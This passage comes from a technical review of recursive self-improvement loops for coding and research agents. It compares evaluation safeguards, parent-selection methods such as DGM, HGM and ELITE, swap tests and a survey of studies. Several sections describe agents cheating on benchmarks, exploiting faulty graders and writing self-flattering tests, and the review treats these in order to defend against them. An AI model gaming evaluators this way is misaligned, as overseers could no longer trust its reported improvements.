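| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard rule is to count attempts that involve cheating as failures. Leaving them out instead removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the resulting estimates robust.

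How developers score cheated attempts could also reverse an acceptance decision. Suppose the incumbent solves 33 of 60 bugs honestly, or 55%. The candidate solves 30 honestly, cheats on 12 and fails 18. If cheating counts as failure, the candidate scores 50% and the loop rejects it. If the developers leave out the cheated attempts, it scores 30 out of 48, or 62.5%. If they count them as successes, it scores 70%. Developers should define cheating and choose the scoring rule before the run, because once they have seen the results they can pick a rule to justify either decision.

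Excluding cheated attempts from the score is a particularly bad rule in a self-modification loop, because an agent could raise its score by cheating only on bugs it cannot fix. Counting cheated attempts as failures removes that incentive, but only if somebody detects the cheating. The developers could also reject any candidate that cheats, since later versions might inherit the method. They would then need to confirm each case by hand, because a false alarm would make them discard a good candidate.

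### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The first protection is to run the evaluator where the agent cannot read or change it. Ganesan's system runs each improver and each scorer in its own fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and, by default, no network access. The improver's container never holds the scoring code, the private tasks or the passwords, and the system does not rely on the agent's account of what it ran.

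Isolation also makes it harder for an agent to tailor a change to the gate. In the proof by Moser and colleagues, the candidate needs the gate's code to defeat it. An agent without the code can still learn something about the gate by seeing which changes pass.

Putting a metric in a separate container does not correct its flaws. Two of the scoring programs that Ganesan's operator wrote had faults that agents could exploit for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. If the bug-fixing agent's score ignores readability, the code can become harder to read even if the agent cannot tamper with the score.

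Sometimes developers have to change the evaluator, such as to repair a fault. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests freezing a set of candidates and scoring all of them with the old evaluator, the new one and a protected reference. For the bug-fixing agent, the reference could be engineers' verdicts on the same patches, which would help decide which evaluator to trust when the two disagree. The reference has to be independent of the evaluators, because an evaluator tested only on labels it helped to select will seem more accurate than it is.

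### Hiding the test and limiting feedback

Isolation doesn't stop the agent from adapting to a test it takes repeatedly, as the walking controller did. Developers can make this harder by drawing the seeds and tasks from a hidden collection and changing them between rounds, as long as both versions being compared get the same ones.

Hidden tasks protect only against adaptation to particular cases. If every task has the same fault, such as a grader that does not recalculate, exploiting that fault also works on tasks the agent has never seen. Hidden opponents similarly protect against overfitting to a tournament's pool of opponents.

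The feedback should be no more detailed than the improver needs. The fluid task shows what precise errors can reveal, and even an accept-or-reject decision reveals a little each time. Developers can give the improver full logs on separate training tasks, as under REUSE, and withhold the results on the hidden tasks.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

A self-modifying agent often writes tests along with its changes, which can help it find mistakes. These tests become a problem when they are the only basis for keeping a change. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had seven language models write programs to play five Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both its program and the tests for it. The researchers then evaluated the final programs in games the model never saw.

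In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, but 15 of the programs played worse than random moves. Six of those 15 were Pong programs that lost every point, which is only slightly worse than random play, but others clearly failed. GPT-5.5 gave its Seaquest program a perfect score, but the program earned 0 points in the hidden games, compared with 68 for random moves.

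Part of the gap comes from unfamiliar conditions. For instance, the models did not know that the hidden games could repeat the program's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Still, a test that gives full marks to a program that scores nothing in the hidden games is useless for deciding whether to run it. The gap can arise without deliberate cheating, because a model that misunderstands the game can write the same misunderstanding into both the program and its tests.

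Stricter rules for the agent's own tests did not solve the problem. One rule let the agent change its tests only if the changes made them stronger, and another required the program to beat a trivial opponent. On Breakout, each rule led to worse final programs than no protection did for four of six models.

Guo and colleagues then added a fixed external audit, which the agent could neither write nor inspect. It accepts a candidate if

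candidate's audit score ≥ incumbent's audit score − permitted loss,

and otherwise restores the incumbent along with its tests. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted the change. Average Breakout scores rose for all six models, for example from 7.9 to 30.0 with Gemini-3-Flash. When the audit also revealed its scores, results were worse for five models and equal for one, although three runs per model are too few to establish the size of that effect.

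In the main comparison, the number of proposed changes differed between methods. In a smaller trial where every method had the same number, the average final score on Breakout was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests could reject a change, and 15.4 with the external audit. Most of the gain in that trial therefore came from being able to reject changes and return to the previous version, and the external audit added less than the main results suggest.

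There is also a mathematical limit on any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance of rejecting a good candidate and β the chance of accepting a bad one. Guo and colleagues show that

α + β ≥ 1 − D,

where D is the largest difference between good and bad candidates in the probability of any visible result. Suppose the only evidence is whether a candidate passes the agent's own tests, and good candidates pass 95% of the time and bad ones 90%. D is then 0.05, so the two error rates add up to at least 95%. Accepting every candidate that passes would reject 5% of the good ones and let through 90% of the bad.

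An external audit helps only if it reliably separates good candidates from bad ones. In one run, the audit accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the hidden games from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates.

### Reading the accepted changes

Somebody should read each accepted change and check how it raised the score, as the missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine show. Edits to logging, file access or anything else that gives the evaluator data need especially close review. So does any change that raises the score by a large amount, though smaller exploits would stay below a threshold like Ganesan's, and several could add up.

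A reviewer with little time could start with patches that change different files and functions from the programmers' own fixes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 4,892 patches from ten agents, which found such differences even in some patches that passed the tests. A difference does not prove that a patch is wrong. Review can still miss an exploit spread over several harmless-looking changes, and a persuasive explanation can mislead the reviewer.

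### A sealed final test

The last protection is a held-out test that the developers use only at the end. For the bug-fixing agent, it should include new bugs and a different way of grading the fixes, such as tests written by engineers who have not seen the selection tests. New tasks alone would have exposed the walking controller, but detecting the spreadsheet exploit required a different grader.

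If the selection score has risen and the sealed score has not, the developers know that something went wrong, but not which change caused it. The cause may also be ordinary overfitting rather than gaming. To find the change, the developers can score intermediate versions on the sealed tasks, starting in the middle and halving the range each time. If one exploit appeared and every later version kept it, six tests are enough to find it among 40 accepted changes. The repaired agent then needs new sealed tasks, because the old ones were used to guide the repair.

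## Choosing which version to change next on a limited budget

Every test and every new version costs money. Suppose the developers of the bug-fixing agent can afford 800 attempts, where an attempt is one version trying to fix one bug. They have to decide which version to use now and which to change next. Many loops use a single score for both decisions, keeping the highest-scoring version and building on it.

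The best version to use can differ from the best version to change next. One version might solve 33 of 60 bugs by trying each bug five times, but have code so tangled that most further changes break it. Another might solve 30 and have short, tidy code. Users are better off with the first version, but changing the second may lead to better versions later.

Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, separates choosing which version to change next from choosing which version to use at the end, in an agent that plays text-based games. Before each round, the language model picks an earlier version to build on and records the reason for the choice, the expected improvement and what result would prove that expectation wrong. After the round, it stores several versions that go in different directions, not just the best scorer. A separate step at the end of the run picks the version to use.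 The agent gained up to 39 points over its starting harness on some games and nothing on NetHack, which was beyond the model's ability. Because these gains are measured against the starting harness, they don't show how much separating the two decisions contributed.

### Why the best scorer can be a dead end

A loop that always builds on its highest-scoring version can find only improvements that raise the score at every step. Suppose an agent can edit a file only by overwriting the whole file. Adding a tool that edits single lines might lower the score at first, because the agent's instructions still describe the old tool. Updating the instructions to match would then raise the score far above the original. But the loop would return to the old version after the first change lowered the score, so it would never update the instructions.

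Researchers in evolutionary computing met this problem long before language models. A robot in a maze, for example, might score higher the closer it gets to the exit. If a dead end lies right beside the exit, the search keeps sending robots into it, because leaving it means first moving away from the exit. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search ignores the score and favours robots that end up somewhere new, so it eventually tries the longer route. In a large space of programs, however, most new behaviour is useless, so quality-diversity methods sort candidates by what they do and keep the best of each kind.

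Zhang and colleagues cite work of both kinds as early approaches to open-ended search, which keeps producing new and useful results without aiming for one fixed goal. The archive in their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) follows the same idea, since any version in it can become the parent of the next one.

### How DGM picks a parent

DGM gives each version i in the archive a weight

wᵢ = sᵢ × hᵢ, where sᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (αᵢ − 0.5))) and hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ).

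Here αᵢ is the version's score between 0 and 1, and nᵢ is the number of its direct offspring that can still edit code. A version's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Only a version with a perfect score has no chance. The table shows these chances for an invented archive of three versions.

| Score | Working offspring | s | h | Weight | Chance of selection |
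|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 25% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 69% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.024 | 6% |

The highest-scoring version has already had four working offspring, so the rule now favours the second-best, which has had none. Without those offspring, the highest-scoring version would have a 63% chance of being chosen.

The formula for s suits agents that score between about 20% and 50%, as DGM's did. A rise from 20% to 45% multiplies a version's weight by eight, while a rise from 60% to 85% multiplies it by only 1.3. If a run started from a stronger agent, scores would therefore have little effect on which version is chosen unless the developers raised the formula's midpoint above 0.5.

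The term h, which Zhang and colleagues call a novelty bonus, depends on how many offspring a version has, not on whether it does anything new. Two nearly identical versions without offspring both get the full bonus. DGM's archive is therefore less selective than a quality-diversity archive, which would keep only the better of the two.

To test the rule, Zhang and colleagues replaced it in two further experiments, again with 80 new versions each.

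| Parent of the next version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by DGM's rule | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working version, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The run without an archive hardly improved on the starting agent. But it also dropped selection by score, because it built on the latest working version however badly that version did. A single harmful change could therefore hold back every later version. The second row, where each change builds on the best scorer, is a fairer test of what DGM's rule adds, because a loop that accepts only improvements does the same.

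The 10.3-point difference on SWE-bench comes from one run of each kind and is between one and a half and two standard errors, depending on how many tasks the final agents were tested on. The Polyglot evidence is stronger, because DGM's three runs there gave similar results and the best-scorer run scored more than 10 points below their average. The run without an archive cost about $10,000, less than half as much as DGM's main run, probably in part because DGM runs more tests on its stronger versions.

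In DGM's SWE-bench run, two versions in the best agent's line of descent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, yet their descendants eventually outscored every earlier version. A rule that always chose the best scorer would have dropped both. The two versions may not have been worse than their parents, since a score on 60 tasks can easily be several points too low by chance. An archive helps in either case because it keeps low-scoring versions available for further changes.

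DGM's search is only partly open-ended, because DGM cannot change its own rules for the archive or for choosing parents, and it uses the same benchmark throughout. Opponents that improve along with the agent, by contrast, keep making the test harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting DGM's tasks evolve too.

### Judging a version by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges a parent by its descendants' results. It is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the term clade for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* first measures how well a version's own score predicts its descendants' success. After each run, the researchers correlated every parent's score with the best score among its descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

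| Predictor | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, in SICA's run | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Own score, in DGM's run | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Results pooled over the clade, in HGM's run | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These correlations give more weight to versions with more tests. With equal weights, HGM's correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51, only slightly above SICA's 0.44 and DGM's 0.41.

Part of the mismatch also comes from how the researchers measured it. The starting agent usually has one of the lowest scores, but every other version descends from it, so the best version of the run always counts as its descendant. This alone lowers the correlation. The pooled predictor also includes the results of some descendants, which a version's own score does not. The researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant to avoid using the answer to predict itself, but the other branches still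 provide some information about it. The figures therefore support using descendants' results once they exist, but are weaker evidence about how to judge a version that has none.

HGM's estimate for a version is

(tests passed by the version and all its descendants) / (tests taken by the version and all its descendants).

Suppose the bug-fixing agent's starting version R solves 30 of 60 tasks. Version A, made from R, solves 12 of 20. Version B, made from A, solves 4 of 20.

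| Version | Own score | Pooled estimate | Chance of being the next parent, DGM's rule | Chance, HGM's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 50% | 46/100 = 46% | 38% | about 73% |
| A | 60% | 16/40 = 40% | 55% | about 26% |
| B | 20% | 4/20 = 20% | 7% | about 1% |

A has the highest score and is probably the best version to use now. But R's only direct offspring gained 10 points, while A's lost 40. Perhaps the change that created A made its code hard to modify. If later offspring follow the same pattern, R is the better parent despite its lower score. One offspring each is weak evidence, so HGM still gives A about one chance in four.

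Those chances come from Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. HGM draws a random number for each version from a beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the results so far. The version with the highest draw becomes the parent. A version with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. As the budget runs out, HGM narrows the distributions and increasingly favours the versions with the highest estimates.

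### When to create a version and when to test one

DGM tests each new version as soon as it exists. HGM decides at every step whether to create a version or to give an existing one a single further task. It creates a version if

N^0.6 ≥ number of versions,

where N is the number of tests so far. After 100 tests this allows about 16 versions, with an average of six tests each. After 800 tests it allows about 55, with an average of 14 or 15.

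HGM chooses which version to test by a similar random draw, using each version's own results but not those of its descendants. Strong versions therefore get most of the tests, and a version that fails its first few soon gets hardly any more, though this method lacks the error guarantee of a formal stopping rule. Broken offspring also get too few tests to ruin their parent's estimate. If nine offspring each fail all three of their tests and a tenth passes 40 of 50, the ten together have still passed 52%.

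A third rule picks the version to use at the end by ranking the versions by a percentile of the same distribution. With the first percentile, a version that solved 9 of 10 tasks rates about 53%, and one that solved 45 of 60 rates about 60%, so the second ranks higher despite its lower raw score. This caution matters because HGM runs many tests at once and easy tasks finish first, which inflates early scores. The researchers saw many versions succeed on their first ten tasks and then do much worse, but the effect almost disappeared after 50 tasks.

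### What the theorem assumes

A version's true value is the expected final score if the search continues and then returns a version from its clade. The paper also proves that anyone who knew this value exactly could make the same choices as a Schmidhuber Gödel machine that decides after each change whether to keep the parent or the child.

The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters and that tests are repeatable, so an earlier test does not affect a later one. It also assumes that each modification uses exactly one unit of a known budget and that searching for proofs uses none. Testing uses none either, because the machine already has a measure of how good each version is. In a real run, testing can take the largest share of the budget.

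Nobody knows the true values, so the theorem does not show that HGM's choices are close to optimal. The true value depends on the best version the search will eventually produce, whereas HGM's estimate is an average over the versions that already exist. Giving strong versions more tests moves the average towards the best one, but the two can still differ widely.

### HGM's results

The researchers gave HGM, DGM and SICA the same starting agent and 800 tests each. In the SWE-bench runs, GPT-5 wrote the changes to the agent and the smaller GPT-5 mini solved the tasks, while two Qwen models did the same jobs for Polyglot.

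| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | Not completed | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA's SWE-bench run hit repeated errors after 360 tests because its inputs became too long for the model. HGM beats DGM by two tasks on each benchmark, but the paper gives only one result per method, so the ranking could be due to chance. HGM's saving in computing time is much larger. All three methods had the same testing allowance, but HGM can create some versions while it tests others, so its processors are idle for less time.

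In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised a GPT-5 mini agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the run had not used, the agent's score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. This gain was about two-thirds as large as the gain on the tasks used for selection.

### Learning more from each test

HGM and DGM show the improver the log of one failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, keeps HGM's rules for choosing parents and tests but often shows the improver two logs. Sometimes both come from the same agent on different tasks, so the improver can look for a shared weakness. Other times they come from two agents on different branches that tried the same task. If one solved it and the other failed, the improver works out what the successful agent did differently and adapts that to the failing agent's code. The logs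 already exist, so these comparisons need no extra tests. When testing agents, the system also gives priority to tasks that some version has failed, which produces more pairs to compare.

Suppose a failed task depends on six parts of the harness, one of which is faulty. An improver that picks a part at random finds the fault one time in six. If a second failed task has the same cause but shares only two of those parts, the improver can compare the failures and pick from the shared parts, which raises its chance to one in two. *Mendel Gödel Machine* proves a general version of this advantage, assuming the comparison is sound. If the two failures have different causes, the shared parts may all be working, and the improver would then be looking in the wrong place.

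With 200 tests and 24 new versions each, HGM solved 73.3% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the new system solved 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. On Polyglot, the new system led by 15 points. Its Polyglot score is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of tasks, because it did just as well on all 225 exercises, scoring 93.3%. Its Polyglot agent also solved 26.7% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for HGM's.

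The evidence that the comparisons caused the improvement is weaker. Without comparisons between tasks, the system scored 79.7% on Polyglot, and without comparisons between branches it scored 74.6%. Both figures are close to HGM's 77.9%, although each run still used one of the two comparisons. Either the comparisons work only together, or the full run happened to find an unusually good change. Repeated runs could settle this, but the paper reports few because of the cost.

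### Scoring an edit before running it

Another way to run fewer tests is to predict which edits are worth testing. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, published in October 2026, describes a system that proposes eight edits at a time and tests only the one with the highest predicted score. An embedding model converts the text of each edit into 1,536 numbers, which the system condenses into eight. It then predicts the new version's score as a weighted sum of those eight numbers and the parent's score.

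To set the weights, each run first makes 96 edits and tests each one four times on 16 tasks. The resulting predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.34 with measured scores, so edits predicted to do well often do badly. The table shows averages over 12 runs on tasks not used in the search. HumanEval+ is a set of short programming problems. Every method except the starting harness had the same number of tests.

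| Method | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | Polyglot, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Prediction from the parent's score alone | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| HGM's way of choosing a parent | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Prediction from the parent's score and the edit | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

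Considering the edit seems to help, since the full formula does better than using the parent's score alone in all four columns. The lead over HGM's rule is less certain. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, it is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7. The comparison also uses only part of HGM, because every new version was tested on the same full set of tasks instead of one task at a time.

The method also did not reduce the total number of tests. On HumanEval+, about 86% of the 8,496 tests in each run went into setting the weights. The search then needed 24 new versions, compared with 176 under HGM's rule. The savings would be large if developers could set the weights once and reuse them in many runs, but the experiment does not show whether old weights would still work, because it used new ones in each run.

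### Accepting changes without testing them

ELITE, from November 2026, combines ideas from seven untested variants into one successor in each round. A fixed program checks only that the successor compiles, stays within the permitted files, calls its tools in the right format and can run its main sequence of steps. If the successor passes, it replaces the current agent, whether or not it solves more tasks.

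In their comparison on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, Ren and colleagues also recorded what each search cost. The figures below are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| Tasks solved in each run | 52, 51, 53 | 52, 53, 54 | 52, 51, 51 |
| Tests during the search | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Attempted modifications | 25 | 59 | 80 |
| Hours | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
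| Model cost | $45 | $30 | $8 |

ELITE was 8.8 times as fast as DGM and 3.2 times as fast as HGM. Running time depends partly on how much each system runs in parallel, but ELITE also used about 1/36 as many tokens as DGM and 1/26 as many as HGM. Because the model was so cheap, this saved only $22 to $37 per run. At the prices of DGM's original experiment, it could save thousands of dollars.

Sixty tasks are too few to rank these systems. At a score of 86%, the standard error is about 4.5 points, while ELITE trails DGM by 1.1 points and HGM by 2.8. Running each system three times reduces the effect of luck within a run, but every run uses the same tasks. If two agents get different results on 10% of tasks, a gap of 2.8 points would need about 500 tasks to reach two standard errors, and a gap of 1.1 would need more than 3,000, far more than SWE-bench Pro offers.

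The comparison is also biased against ELITE, because DGM and HGM had used these 60 tasks to steer their searches. On the two transfer benchmarks, ELITE scored higher than both. It also improved a stronger starting agent, Claude Opus 5.5 with a widely used minimal harness, raising its score from 71.7% to 83.3% on the Pro tasks and by 6 to 8 points on the other two benchmarks.

ELITE gives up the ability to detect when a working change has made the agent worse. In one run, it accepted five successors in ten rounds. When Ren and colleagues tested them afterwards, the score had risen from 60.0% to 86.7% overall but had fallen twice along the way. The first successor had already reached 81.7%. If the run had stopped after one of the drops, ELITE would have output a worse version than one it had already produced. It also keeps no archive, so it cannot go back to an earlier version.

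ELITE also works without logs of its agents' runs. It can find weaknesses that are visible in the code, such as a tool that hides error messages, but not language model behavior that appears only when an agent works on real bugs. The checks can also be wrong. In the same run, they rejected seven of 48 variants, six of them by mistake.

Developers could recover much of this information with a small round of tests at the end. Testing the starting agent and the five accepted successors on 60 new tasks would take 360 attempts, fewer than half as many as DGM or HGM used. This would reveal any large drop in performance and give developers some basis for choosing a version, but 60 tasks would be too few to distinguish versions whose scores differ by only a few points.

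## Checking whether the whole run improved the agent

Suppose the bug-fixing agent's run has ended after 80 rounds, with 12 changes accepted and the score on the selection set up from 30% to 50%. Neither number alone is strong evidence that the agent improved. A formula in the census by Chen and colleagues implies that, if errors in the test scores are independent, a loop that accepts every new record score would accept about four of 80 changes even if none of them helped.

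The developers may also want to claim more than that the agent improved. Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims about a finished run, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The final agent is better than the first | Both attempt held-out tasks with the same budget, and an independent grader scores them | A higher score on the selection set |
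| Gains accumulate | Versions from several rounds take the same held-out tasks | A test of the last version only |
| Gains recur | Two or more fresh runs of the whole loop, each with a held-out test | Repeated tests of one finished agent |
| The improver is better | An earlier and a later improver start from the same system with the same budget | A better final agent |
| Improver gains grow | The improver test, repeated over the course of the run | Scores that rise faster and faster |

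A loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the first three claims, and many useful systems are of this kind.

### The final agent, the path to it and fresh runs

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested their system AIDE² on several of these claims. The system rewrites a research agent whose job is to improve other programs, such as code that trains a machine-learning model. An outer agent proposes each rewrite, and the system keeps it only if the research agent's average score on hidden data rises. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people at the company Weco had developed over two years scored 0.749.

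The run had used the hidden data to help choose rewrites, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in it, covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and a weather-forecasting program. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, which is good evidence for the first claim. The weather benchmark is a single task with three attempts per agent, but both evolved versions tested on it found the same kind of numerical improvement on every attempt, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable one at most once.

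The evidence that the agent kept improving throughout the run is mixed. The version from step 47 and the final version, from step 85, both beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. The final version did better than the step 47 version on programming contests and research code, but worse on machine-learning competitions and weather. The selection score rose in the second half of the run, but the agent did not clearly get better in general.

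Tests between rounds can also show when a run should stop. Chen and colleagues cite a system for reading electrocardiograms whose error rate on its feedback data fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the gain was 13.1 points in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when scores on three of the benchmarks fell. Comparing only the first and last versions would have shown a gain of more than 16 points, but not that progress had almost stopped.

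For the third claim, Srikanth and colleagues ran their whole loop twice more, and it accepted two rewrites in one run and four in the other. This suggests the loop can find improvements repeatedly. However, they tested only agents from the main run on the four outside benchmarks, so it is uncertain whether the gains from the other two runs carry over to new tasks.

Two successful runs are weak evidence of reliability. A loop that works only half the time has a 25% chance of succeeding twice in a row and about a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Developers should also decide beforehand whether to estimate the average gain or the chance of any gain. A loop that gains 30 points in one run and nothing in the next two has an average gain of 10 points, but a customer who runs it once will probably get nothing.

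### The swap test

The fourth claim, that the improver has become better, is harder to test because the agent and the improver usually change together. Suppose the bug-fixing agent's score on held-out bugs rises from 30% to 35% in the first 20 rounds. The improver then rewrites its own instructions, and in the next 20 rounds the score rises from 35% to 50%. The rewritten improver seems three times as good as the original, because the score rose by 15 points instead of 5.

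In a swap test, the developers give each improver a copy of the same agent and the same budget, then test the resulting agents on held-out tasks. This example uses two starting agents and invented results.

| Starting agent | After 20 rounds with the original improver | After 20 rounds with the rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, 30% | 35%, from the run itself | 35% |
| Agent from round 20, 35% | 50% | 50%, from the run itself |

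The two improvers do equally well when they start from the same agent. The final agent is 20 points better than the first, but the improver is no better. The agent from round 20 was easier to improve. Perhaps an earlier change had given it a tool for running tests, and many later changes help only an agent that can see test results.

An improver may also get better while the gains shrink, because the agent already solves nearly everything it can. The run fills only two of the table's four cells, so it can't show whether the improver or the agent caused the change in gains. Chen and colleagues prove that if the agent's state fully determines its improver, more runs of the same kind don't help either. Developers have to run an improver on an agent it did not originally work on.

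Starting from two agents with equal scores is not enough for a fair comparison, because one may be much easier to improve. For example, one agent might score 0 because it cannot fix bugs, and another because it returns correct fixes in the wrong format. Almost any improver could make the second agent much better in one round.

In some systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the coding agent edits its own code, so there is no separate improver. Developers can still run a swap test by having the first and last agents each modify a copy of the first agent. DGM's designers instead compared their main run with one in which the original agent wrote every modification. The two runs soon contained different agents to improve, so the comparison does not isolate the improver's ability.

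One of the few matched swap tests comes from a system called MetaRSI. Its developers made two copies of a released system and improved one with the original improver and the other with an updated version. According to Chen and colleagues, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

A difference of 2.3 points can easily be due to chance. If runs varied as much as DGM's three runs on Polyglot, the developers would need eight runs per improver for that difference to reach two standard errors. At the price of DGM's main run, those 16 runs would cost about $350,000. A swap test can use shorter runs, but it then measures only how well each improver does over a short period.

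### Attempts to measure the improver

Eric Zelikman and colleagues built a comparison of this kind into their Self-Taught Optimizer in 2023. Its first improver was a short program that asked a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returned the highest-scoring one. They scored each improver I by its meta-utility:

meta-utility of I = average over tasks of u(I(u, s)),

where s is the task's starting solution, u is the function that scores a solution, and I(u, s) is the solution the improver returns. The system then applied the improver to its own code, with the meta-utility as the score to raise. Suppose the first improver turns a set of starting solutions into ones that score 0.50 on average, and a later improver reaches 0.60 from the same solutions. The later one is then the better improver on those tasks, at least if both had the same budget. Chen and colleagues report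 that on held-out tasks the self-improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the agent rewrite the procedure that decides what to change, which DGM keeps fixed. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. They tested it on work where skill at the task does not necessarily help with rewriting code. The tasks included predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour while it learns. The table gives scores on held-out tasks. Scores for the three systems that search for improvements are medians of five runs.

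| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Letting the meta agent change clearly helped, although the lead over the hand-adapted DGM is not statistically significant. The rise from 0 in paper review makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the starting agent scored 0 for answering in the wrong format. An agent that guessed at random in the right format would probably have scored about 0.5.

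To measure the meta agent separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. A fixed meta agent makes up to k new task agents from a given one. They then run the new agent with the best validation score on a held-out test, and imp@k is its gain over the starting agent. They used a task not used in the earlier runs, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems, and allowed 50 changes. The evolved parts came from the runs on paper review and robot rewards.

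| Meta agent | Starting task agent | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.130 |
| Initial | Evolved | 0.100 | 0.000 to 0.560 |
| Evolved | Initial | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The first and third rows form a swap test, since only the meta agent differs. Chen and colleagues did not count *Hyperagents* as a swap test because the transfer experiment they examined changed both parts together. The 3 November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* also reports the parts separately, and nearly all the benefit comes from the meta agent. This is strong evidence that the meta agent became better at improving agents outside coding, at least for weak starting agents.

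But the initial task agent again scored 0 because of its answer format, so much of the 0.620 may reflect the ability to notice and fix that fault. A swap test that started from a working grader would be more informative. Zhang and colleagues did start one run from a human-designed grader, and the evolved meta agent raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. However, they report no run in which the initial meta agent started from the same grader.

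Zhang and colleagues also let whole hyperagents keep changing for 200 rounds on the grading task. Those that started with the evolved parts reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. The evolved improver's main advantage may be speed. This result does not establish the fifth claim, which would require an advantage that grows over several swap tests. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

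Srikanth and colleagues made a similar comparison with a much stronger starting agent. During their eight-day run, the human-built agent proposed every rewrite, so the improver never changed. For their ignition test, they took a copy of the evolved agent from step 47 and had either the human-built agent or the evolved agent propose 50 steps of rewrites to it. Over three runs each, the final scores averaged 0.782 with the human-built agent and 0.780 with the evolved one. Runs with the evolved agent got close to their final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion. Both averages are close to the 0.778 that the original run reached, so perhaps there was little left to gain on those tasks with either agent.

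### What 114 studies tested

To find out how often researchers run these tests, Chen and colleagues searched for preprints with the phrase "recursive self-improvement", or a close variant, in the title or abstract. They found 173 from before 18 October 2026. In 114 of these, the researchers ran a self-improvement loop and evaluated the result, and in 90 of the 114 they call their own system recursively self-improving. The table covers those 90.

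| Reported test | Studies |
|---|---|
| Any evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Evaluation on tasks unused for selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Evaluation across rounds, among studies that claim accumulating gains | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| A control with the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Independent evaluation of two or more reruns | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A matched swap test, among studies that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

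Most researchers evaluate their final agent on something other than the development tasks. The gap between 90% and 60% is made up of 14 studies that also used the evaluation tasks for selection, five that used held-out tasks for only part of the main result, and eight that don't explain how the two sets of tasks relate. Far fewer researchers repeat the run, and 66 studies either report a single run or don't say how many runs they did.

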